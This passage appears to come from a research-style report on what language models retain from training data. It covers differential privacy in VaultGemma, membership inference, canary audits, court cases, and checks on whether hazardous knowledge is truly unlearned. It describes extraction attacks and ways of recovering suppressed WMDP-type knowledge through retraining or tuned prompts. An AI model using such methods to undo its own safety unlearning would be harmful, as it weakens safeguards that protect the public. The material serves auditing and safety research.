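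Bourne and Allison measure an attack's error relative to the error of the best guess an attacker could make without the model. For photographs of celebrities' faces, they prove that at an ε of 16 any attack has, on average, at least 51 percent of that error. A classifier trained with these settings was 96.1 percent accurate, one percentage point below a classifier trained without privacy protection. Since the limit is an average over photographs, an attacker could reconstruct some of them more accurately.

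### VaultGemma

The main language model trained with differential privacy from the start is VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained it on the 13-trillion-token data mixture of an earlier model, Gemma 2, and describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model trained this way. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as its example of private pretraining.

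VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. If the 13 trillion tokens filled 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence had a chance of about 1 in 24,500 of being in any given batch, and training used it about four times. With a σ of 0.614, the noise is smaller than the largest contribution one sequence can make, so most of the protection comes from how rarely each sequence is sampled.

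With these numbers, Bourne and Allison's method gives a ceiling of about 0.0016 bits per sequence. If the network's estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter were divided evenly among the sequences, each would get about 0.28 bits. Private training therefore limits what the network can retain about the average sequence to less than a hundredth of that share.

Sinha and colleagues also ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of the training data. They detected no memorization, even when they accepted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 percent. Every earlier Gemma model they compared showed measurable memorization. A failed extraction proves little by itself, but this result is consistent with the proven limit.

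### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, which often doesn't correspond to one document because Sinha and colleagues packed short documents together and split long ones across several sequences. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each repetition counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

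Cuff and Yu state the standard result that, for k sequences together, ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The table applies this to VaultGemma.

| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0000000009 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

A δ above 1 sets no limit, so this formula gives no guarantee for a text that occupies 13 or more sequences, such as a novel of 100,000 tokens, which occupies about 98.

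The formula stops giving a useful limit well before the protection itself fails. Extending Bourne and Allison's calculation to several sequences at once gives a ceiling that grows roughly with the square of the number of sequences. For VaultGemma, the ceiling is about 0.08 bits for a sequence repeated seven times and about 15 bits for the whole novel, which contains 300,000 bits. For a 1,000-token text with several thousand copies, the ceiling exceeds the 3,000 bits in the text, so it no longer limits how much of the text the model could retain.

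A developer can choose a larger unit, such as all of one patient's records, and clip its total contribution to C. This requires knowing which records belong together, which is feasible for a hospital's files but very hard for web pages. Achieving the same ε for larger units also takes more noise or more data.

Even with a well-chosen unit, the guarantee limits only what a model can learn from a record beyond what the rest of the data reveals. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database in which every entry is the same yes-or-no answer. A private average of the entries reveals almost exactly what everyone answered, although no single entry affected the result much. Similarly, if a patient's diagnosis appears in letters to five relatives, the model can still learn it from those letters when the patient's own record is protected.

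### The cost in ability

The most common objection to private training is that it lowers accuracy too much. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without privacy, and with a version of GPT-2 from 2019. The scores below are percentages on tests of easy science questions (ARC-Easy), plausible continuations of a text (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

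| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

"VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model" concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3, the non-private model used for comparison, also has a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between the two. The largest loss is on general knowledge. Feldman's analysis of rare examples would predict this, because a model that can retain almost nothing from a single sequence has to learn each fact from many sequences.

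Ramesh and colleagues had the models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent and Gemma 3 scored 50.4 percent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although the Wikipedia articles were written after its training had ended. When VaultGemma had failed to learn a fact, it often stated a false one instead. One possible reason is that private training spreads the model's probability over more candidate tokens, including wrong ones, an effect Ramesh and colleagues measured in privately fine-tuned models.

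They also trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at an ε of 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment used only 30 facts, and noise does more damage when there are fewer records to outweigh it. These thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma, which answered some trivia questions correctly at an ε of 2.

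Large batches reduce the relative effect of the noise, but they take a lot of data and computation. VaultGemma's training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, and the software had to clip each sequence's gradient separately. Sinha and colleagues could predict the final loss to within 1 percent from smaller runs, which should help in planning larger models. But the largest open models have over a thousand times as many parameters as VaultGemma, and its results don't show how much ability a model of that size would lose if it were trained privately.

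One response is to accept a larger ε. When Hayes and colleagues privately fine-tuned an image classifier, its accuracy was 61.9 percent at an ε of 1, 89.1 percent at 10 and 91.3 percent at 100, compared with 93.9 percent without privacy. An ε of 10 may be reasonable for preventing someone from recovering whole records, but it is a poor choice if the secret is short or if being in the dataset is itself sensitive, as it would be for a clinic's patients.

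Another option is to limit private training to the sensitive data. A developer can pretrain a model on public text without privacy protection, then fine-tune it privately on hospital letters or, as in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), on a company's code. This takes much less computation than private pretraining, but the model may learn little from the private data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products that didn't exist when it was first trained. On those topics, the share of supported claims rose from 32.9 to 37.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 33.8 percent with private fine-tuning at an ε of 16. At an ε of 8, it fell slightly, to 31.6 percent.

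Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect the pretraining data. If a patient's letter was on a web page in that data, the model may be able to reproduce it no matter how much noise the hospital adds during fine-tuning.

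## How can an auditor find out what a model absorbed from sensitive data?

An auditor who suspects that a model trained on sensitive records usually begins with the narrowest question, whether a particular document was in the training data. Membership inference tries to answer this with a yes or no, so even a perfect test yields at most 1 bit, however long the document is. That bit alone can do harm. If a hospital fine-tuned a model only on letters to HIV patients, anyone who learns that a person's letter was in the training data also learns the person's diagnosis.

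### Tests based on loss alone

The simplest test computes a document's loss, which is its code length per token, and declares it a training document if the loss is below a fixed cutoff. Morris and colleagues ran this test on networks of several sizes trained on web text, and fitted a curve to the results:

score = ½ × (1 + 1.34 / (1 + e^(0.034 × (x − 33.14)))).

Here x is proportional to the amount of training data divided by the network's capacity. The paper prints this ratio inverted, but only this version reproduces its predictions. The score combines the share of training documents that the test finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

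To check the curve, they trained networks with 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of three sizes. With 19 million training sequences, the curve predicted a score of 0.95 and the test scored 0.96. With 77 million, the prediction was 0.75 and the result was 0.71. With 171 million, both were 0.55.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the test fails on the average document once a model is trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. They say all contemporary language models reach that ratio, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. The practical limit may be much lower than 100. If the check used 64-token sequences, as the paper's other experiments on text did, the score had already fallen to 0.55 at 7 tokens per parameter.

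The curve describes short texts without duplicates, but a long or repeated document leaves more evidence. The test is also crude, because loss depends mostly on how predictable a text is, whether or not the model trained on it.

### Comparing with reference models

Reference models correct for this. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many models on random subsets of a dataset, as Feldman and Zhang did for images. The models trained with the document give one distribution of losses on it, and the models trained without it give another. The attacker then checks which distribution better fits the target model's loss on the document.

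The same paper changed how researchers score such attacks. An attack that identifies a few patients with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest is more dangerous than one that does slightly better than chance on everyone, though both can have the same average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues therefore count how many training documents an attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags only a tiny share of other documents, such as 0.1 percent.

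Each reference model takes a full training run, so for years researchers tried only weaker attacks on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out whether the earlier results were weak because the attacks were. They used 128 reference models per attack, since doubling that number barely helped. Their main measure was the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The *Hubble* experiments used the same kind of membership score.

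When each model made one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend by size. With the dataset fixed at 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently more vulnerable, as expected from the capacity argument. Repetition also raised the AUC for a model with 44 million parameters, from 0.62 after one pass through its full dataset to 0.74 after two passes through half of it, although the number of tokens processed was the same. The second pass did not help the attack find more documents at very low rates of false accusation.

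For many training documents, the attack had about an even chance of being right, and a different random seed could reverse the result.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership and extraction. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores, 713 were training documents, but an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest of them. This may be because membership tests detect a drop in a document's code length, whereas extraction depends on how many bits remain. A large drop can still leave far too many bits for extraction. Conversely, if training reduces the code length of a piece of boilerplate from 12 bits to 8, the model will produce it about once in 256 attempts, but a membership test will have difficulty distinguishing the 4-bit drop from chance.

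### One document or a collection

The models in that study were small and trained on little text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 4,000 per parameter. Its developer publishes the training data and their exact order, so the researchers could rerun the last 50 billion tokens of training with a few changes. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. For comparison, they used the developer's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

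The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. On average, one exposure shortened the inserted document's code length by 0.032 bits per token more than its partner's. That is 32 bits for a 1,000-token document. If every document in the 50 billion tokens left as much per token, the total would be 1.6 billion bits, which would fit within the estimated capacity of a billion-parameter model.

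The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that the AUC was only 0.77. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, the test found 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. A version that adjusted for the noise in each document's score found 8.8 percent.

A test with these rates is too inaccurate for screening. Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. If the test detects 3.8 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it flags about 8 documents correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than 99 percent of the flagged documents were not in the training data.

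Evidence about a collection adds up much faster. The last column of the table shows how many matched pairs an auditor needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52–0.57 | not reported |
| Public checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.60 | 87 |
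| Same data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Same data in the same order, without the documents | 0.77 | 13 |

A publisher with a few dozen articles could have a strong case that a model was trained on them as a group, but still be unable to prove that it was trained on any particular article. The publisher would need comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use, and a reference model close to the original.

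Detection rates varied with a document's source and the number of copies inserted. Using a separate cutoff for each source, Banaei and colleagues detected 52 percent of question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers from arXiv. The average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, the most they tried. The test detected about 6 percent of papers inserted once, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times, though each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs.

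After both models went through the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, 89 percent of the average effect remained, so developers can't rely on that stage to remove the traces.

### Why old and new texts make a bad comparison

Few auditors have matched documents that were randomly assigned to be included in or left out of training. Many published tests instead compare texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts written later. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, takes its training examples from Wikipedia before 2017 and its unseen examples from after 2023. The later pages mention later events, so a reader could separate the two groups without using the model. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, cite an experiment in which a classifier that only counted words separated such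 groups almost perfectly. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported success of membership tests on language models is largely an artifact of how researchers chose the two groups.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer comparison for the OLMo 2 models. They matched training texts and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, and rejected unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. A word-counting classifier then scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Of 18 membership tests, two tied for the best average score, 0.68. One of these was among the simplest, comparing a text's loss with its size after ordinary file compression. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between the best tests and guessing.

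Even a difference in subject between the tested documents and the comparison documents can mislead an auditor. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted into the training data came from arXiv, and this reduced the encoding length of other arXiv papers, which they had not inserted, by 0.061 bits per token. Training on a particular paper once reduced its encoding length by only a further 0.033 bits per token. When they compared 13 of the uninserted papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Testing more papers would not help, because the error affects all of them in the same direction.

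Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks have a more basic problem than careless benchmarks. To prove that a developer used a document, an accuser must show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had left the document out. Measuring this false positive rate requires training many models without the document, and outsiders have neither the data nor the training procedure behind a commercial model.

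They also reject a substitute test that compares a published text with drafts the author never released. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. A model that never trained on the book would still give the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because it had trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about it. An auditor using this test would then wrongly accuse a developer who had carefully removed the book.

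This argument is strongest for closed models. With an open model such as OLMo 2, an auditor can rerun the last stage of training, and the results above show that a rerun is a good reference for testing a collection. Most auditors can't do this. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes having only one deployed model and no way to train others as the most constrained and most realistic setting.

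### Random canaries

An auditor who acts before training can avoid the problem by planting a canary with randomly chosen content. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, the publisher computes the model's loss on each of the billion possible numbers and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

If the developer never used the article, the model is independent of the publisher's random choice, and the real number is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it ranks among the first k of the candidates is therefore at most

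k / (number of candidates).

Suppose the real number ranks 500th out of a billion. If the model had not trained on that number, the chance of it ranking that high would be 500 in a billion, or 1 in 2 million. The publisher can state this false-positive rate without knowing anything about the rest of the training data. If a billion computations are too many, the publisher can draw 9,999 other numbers at random. If the real number ranks ahead of all of them, the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000.

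The 2019 work that introduced canaries turned the rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A nine-digit number ranked 500th has an exposure of about 21 bits, which is roughly a lower bound on the information the model retained about it. Specifying the number takes about 30 bits without the model, but someone with the model can instead give its position in the ranking, which takes about 9 bits. Exposure can't go above 30 bits here, even if the model would output the number every time.

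One nine-digit number in one article will probably not be enough. The number is only a few tokens long, so at the OLMo 2 experiment's average of 0.032 bits per token, a single exposure would save a fraction of a bit and hardly change the rank. The publisher would need either many copies of the number or the combined ranks from thousands of articles. If the developer used none of those articles, the ranks should average out to the middle of the list.

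The canary must also not appear in other people's writing, or the model could learn it from another source. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a page's code, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't notice. A developer's filters might then remove it, and the test would find nothing even though the developer trained on the article.

They accept two other kinds of proof. The first is a watermark, which a publisher adds by favoring words from a secret, randomly chosen list. This has the same effect as spreading a canary over the whole document. The second is extracting a long passage that the model would have almost no chance of producing without training on it.

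### Putting a floor under epsilon

Canaries can also test a training procedure, because an auditor can turn around the limit that differential privacy places on guessing membership. If the guesses are right a fraction a of the time, then, under pure differential privacy,

ε ≥ ln(a / (1 − a)).

The 2023 paper *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* shows how to do this without retraining. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to insert it, trains the model once, and then uses the model to guess which canaries were inserted. If 600 of 1,000 guesses are right, the formula gives an ε of 0.41. Allowing for lucky guesses, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that ε is at least 0.3.

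If that floor for ε is above the ε that the developer claims, the claim is false, probably because of a bug. If it is below, the auditor can't tell whether training was more private than guaranteed or the attack was too weak. The gap is often large. For a guaranteed ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) cites floors of about 1.3 for audits that use only a model's outputs and about 2.2 for audits with access to its internals. For image classifiers with a guaranteed ε of 8, a one-run audit in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found floors of about 0.39 with optimized canaries and 0.15 with random ones.

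Part of the gap is statistical, because an audit with few canaries cannot confirm a large ε, however much the model leaks. Even if an auditor guessed all 1,000 coin flips correctly, luck could account for enough of them that the lower bound on ε would be only about 5.8.

### A model fine-tuned on patient records

Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's letters makes the model more likely to retain them. It also makes it easier to test whether a particular letter was in the training data, because an auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which has probably never seen the letters. In 2022, Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to identify which medical notes had been used to train models. Comparing each model with a single reference model raised the AUC from 0.66, the best earlier result, to 0.90. The models they tested were small ones that fill in missing words,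 so the result may not apply to current chat models.

The most detailed recent procedure comes from work on a similar problem, private email. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron corpus, which contains about 517,000 originally private emails. They had a language model write 6,000 canary emails at a high temperature, which makes its word choice less predictable. They added a random half of the canaries to the training data, in most tests ten times each, and kept the rest as a control. They scored each canary by how much its log-probability increased during fine-tuning.

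These canaries were easier to detect than earlier designs, including strings of random tokens. The model often failed to learn the random strings unless they were repeated 30 times in training, so a hospital that used them in an audit could wrongly conclude that its model had not absorbed its letters. Mitchell and colleagues also tried to recover text by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and having it generate the next 10. This worked best with less extreme canaries, which look more like real emails.

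They then tested the common precaution of keeping the fine-tuned model secret and releasing only artificial emails that it has written. They generated 100,000 such emails, trained a second model on them, and tested that model for the original canaries. It still revealed some of them, although far less than the fine-tuned model did. A hospital that publishes artificial patient letters instead of its model would reduce the leak but not eliminate it.

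A hospital could adapt the procedure to estimate retained bits, using letters about invented patients so that no real patient is at risk. Suppose it writes 1,000 such letters, adds half of them to the training data, and fine-tunes the model. The code length of the omitted letters falls by 400 bits on average, because the model has learned how the hospital's letters are written, while that of the added letters falls by 900 bits. The 500-bit difference is an estimate of how much the model retained about each added letter. The hospital could also give some invented patients one letter and others ten, to see how much more the model retains about people with long medical histories.

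This gives an average for invented letters. The model might retain much more about a real patient with a very unusual history, and the hospital can't rule that out by testing.

### What each kind of access allows

The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) distinguishes black-box access, which only allows queries to a model, from white-box access, which includes the weights, training data and training settings. It helps an auditor to consider access to the weights and access to the data separately, because developers often release a model's weights without its training data. Each level of access in the table also allows everything listed in the rows above it.

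| Access | Floors an auditor can establish | Ceilings an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Text that the model reproduces | None |
| Weights | Suffix probabilities, exposure of canaries planted earlier, savings in code length against a public model | An average over all documents, if their number is known |
| Training data | Effects on whole collections, using matched documents that were left out | An average that allows for duplicates |
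| Ability to retrain | The effect of leaving a document out, and a floor on epsilon from new canaries | A limit for every record, if the new training run is differentially private |

Some companies provide the probability of each token along with a model's answers, which lets an auditor run most of the tests in the second row without access to the weights.

An auditor can't fill in the right-hand column by testing a finished model's behavior. The averages come from counting parameters and documents, and a limit for every record comes from how noise was added during training. A developer who trained the model with differential privacy can offer such a limit, but the auditor then has to check the training code and logs. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, holds only if the clipping, noise and sampling worked as Google describes.

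### What the law asks

European data-protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so a hospital needs to know whether its model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, which is cited in auditing papers such as *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026). In the board's view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data about people in the training set and of obtaining such data through queries. The assessment must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and national regulators decide case by case.

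This requires more than a failed extraction attempt, since another prompt might succeed, but less than a mathematical proof. A strict differential privacy guarantee, with one patient's records as the protected unit, would be strong evidence. Without one, a hospital has to rely on tests, and the strength of that evidence depends on the attacks it tried.

One question in copyright law is whether the model itself is a copy of a work. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it is a copy of anything it has memorized, according to a summary on Grimmelmann's blog, The Laboratorium (2024). They say the copying happens during training, and reciting the text later is only a symptom of it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) accepts that a model encodes information about its training data but denies that this makes it a copy in the legal sense, partly because a user's prompt is central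 to producing any output. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025) proposes that courts require plaintiffs to prove memorization of a specific work by showing an infringing output.

Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images. Both are first-instance decisions, which higher courts could overturn. Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts have not yet decided the question, although more than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI are pending. US judges have rejected only the broader claim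 that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one. If judges decide that a model contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask for the model to be destroyed.

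The functional approach would leave out much of what a network retains. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, showed signs of having memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but even 100,000 attempts per passage would yield only a small part of it. A court would have to decide how many attempts still count as straightforward. Data-protection law has a similar threshold but covers much smaller amounts of information. A diagnosis is too short for copyright to protect, but if someone can readily extract it from the model along with the patient's name, the model is not anonymous.

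## How can anyone verify that hazardous knowledge has been removed?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. A hospital that wants a model to unlearn one patient's letters can list them, but if a developer wants a model to unlearn how to make biological weapons, nobody has a complete list of the documents it learned from. *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluation, which measures how well an unlearning method does on tests, from verification, which certifies the result with a bounded guarantee. Researchers have published many evaluations for hazardous knowledge, but no way to certify that a model has lost knowledge it once had.

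### Two meanings of removal

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, define exact unlearning as producing a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch achieves this but costs about as much as the original training. Approximate unlearning only has to come statistically close to retraining, in a sense borrowed from differential privacy. For every set S of possible models, it requires

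P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. A looser, "heuristic" kind drops the comparison with retraining and aims only for a model that doesn't produce the unwanted content. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the main methods for language models and found none that produces the equivalent of a retrained model.

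These definitions concern documents. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for a fact instead. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the answer had been different, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally,

I(unlearned weights; answer) = 0.

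When a question has two equally likely answers, the mutual information can be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and only 0 counts as full removal. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

A developer can satisfy the first definition and fail the second. If 10,000 pages give the founding year and the developer retrains without 50 of them, the model has exactly unlearned those 50 pages, but it can still state the year.

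### From one document to a subject

A proven limit on how much a model retains from any one document doesn't limit what it knows about a subject. VaultGemma's limit is about 0.0016 bits for one sequence, but it rises quickly when sequences repeat the same information. If about 80 sequences state the same 10-bit fact, the limit no longer restricts what the model can know about that fact.

Documents that each contribute a negligible amount can also have a large combined effect. Suppose a model trained without a certain 200 documents would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering a question correctly, and each document multiplies the odds by 1.05. Together they multiply the odds by about 17,000 and raise the probability to about 95 percent. Leaving out any one document would lower the probability by only about 0.3 percentage points, so an audit of individual documents would find almost nothing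 to remove.

A model may also learn things that no document states. If one page gives a company's founding year and another mentions that a rival opened three years later, the model can infer when the rival opened. Dai and colleagues found that models learn grammatical constructions partly from sentences that don't contain them. So even if a developer deletes explicit statements of a hazardous fact from the training data and retrains, the new model may still be able to produce the fact.

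### Seven thousand bits of answers

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li and colleagues chose questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazards, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. They expect that a model without this knowledge will also lack much of what builds on it.

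Each of the 3,668 questions has four options, so the correct answers contain 2 bits each, or 7,336 bits in total. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold almost 4 million times as much. Only a network with fewer than about 2,000 parameters would be too small to store the answers. A thousand technical documents of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3 million bits, or 0.01 percent of the larger model's capacity. Capacity estimates are also far too imprecise for an auditor to detect space freed by unlearning.

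A test score does imply a minimum amount of information. If the options give no clues and a model picks the right one with probability a, it must hold at least

2 − h(a) − (1 − a) × log₂ 3 bits

per question, where h(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. At 25 percent accuracy, which is guessing, the minimum is zero. At 64.4 percent, it is about half a bit.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called RMU. It trains a model to scramble its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next, when processing hazardous text, while keeping them the same for harmless text. RMU sharply reduced WMDP scores with little effect on general ability. Li and colleagues reported that neither simple probes of the activations nor adversarial prompts recovered the knowledge.

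Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and others in which RMU, an unlearning method, reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on nearly 1,300 biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. Further training on just five samples from outside the material to be forgotten brought it back to 62.4 percent. This rise corresponds to more than 500 bits of information about the answers. Five texts unrelated to the questions could not have supplied that much, so at least some of the information must have remained in the model.

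### Relearning as an information argument

A relearning test briefly trains an unlearned model to see whether the removed knowledge returns faster than it could be learned for the first time. Early versions counted the training steps needed to recover it. Deeb and Roger point out that this count means little because nobody knows how many steps a model that had truly lost the knowledge would need.

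Their own version avoids this problem by training on some of the removed facts, T, and testing on others, V. If W stands for the unlearned weights, then

I(retrained model; V) ≤ I(W, T; V) = I(T; V) + I(W; V | T).

The retrained model depends only on W, T and random choices made in training, so it can't contain more information about V than W and T do together. If the two groups of facts are independent, I(T; V) is zero, and any information the retrained model contains about V must have come from the weights. Strictly, the last term measures how much someone who already has T can learn about V from the weights, which in the bitwise-sum example was more than someone without T could learn. This is the quantity that matters for safety, because an attacker who can retrain the model on T already has T.

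Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a general academic test, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They split each set into five groups of 157 facts, applied unlearning to all five, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. One of their three unlearning methods was RMU. Another raised the model's loss on the facts to be forgotten while training it normally on other text, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. The measure of success was

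recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Guessing inflates this rate somewhat, because a model that knew nothing would still score 25 percent. If the original model scored 80 percent, a score of 25 percent would count as a recovery rate of 31 percent, and a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean that retraining had restored about 83 percent of the original model's lead over guessing. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU reduced accuracy on other material to 25 percent, retraining brought back most of the event years.

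The exception was a fourth set of invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was below 35 percent with two of the three methods, close to what guessing would give, but remained high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may overstate how well unlearning works.

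They also checked whether the test detects knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent. A high recovery rate therefore shows that knowledge remains. Knowledge could also remain when the recovery rate is low, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some facts might not expose the rest.

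The test also requires facts that can't be inferred from one another. It can't check whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because practicing part of a skill teaches the rest.

### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues object that relearning tests can teach a model things it didn't know. They tested Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, which is a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Training Phi-1.5 on some of TOFU's questions significantly improved its accuracy on questions about different people. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, so the mutual information between the two sets, I(T; V), isn't zero.

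The birthdays that Deeb and Roger used pass this check. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on them after retraining on the other groups, not far above guessing. The check is harder for facts learned in pretraining, because it requires a model of similar ability that never saw them. Some of the accuracy recovered on those facts could come from shared patterns, though the years of some events seem unlikely to reveal most of the others.

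A prompt can also carry answers, as in extraction tests. The attack that Feng and colleagues examined uses a 100-token prompt, which can hold roughly 1,500 bits. They estimate that answering 55 percent of the biology questions correctly takes about 1,430 bits. The formula above gives only about 380 bits, so the prompt has even more spare capacity than they estimate. The attackers tuned the prompt on fewer than ten questions, but they also used the original model, which still had the knowledge, by comparing its activations with those of the unlearned model.

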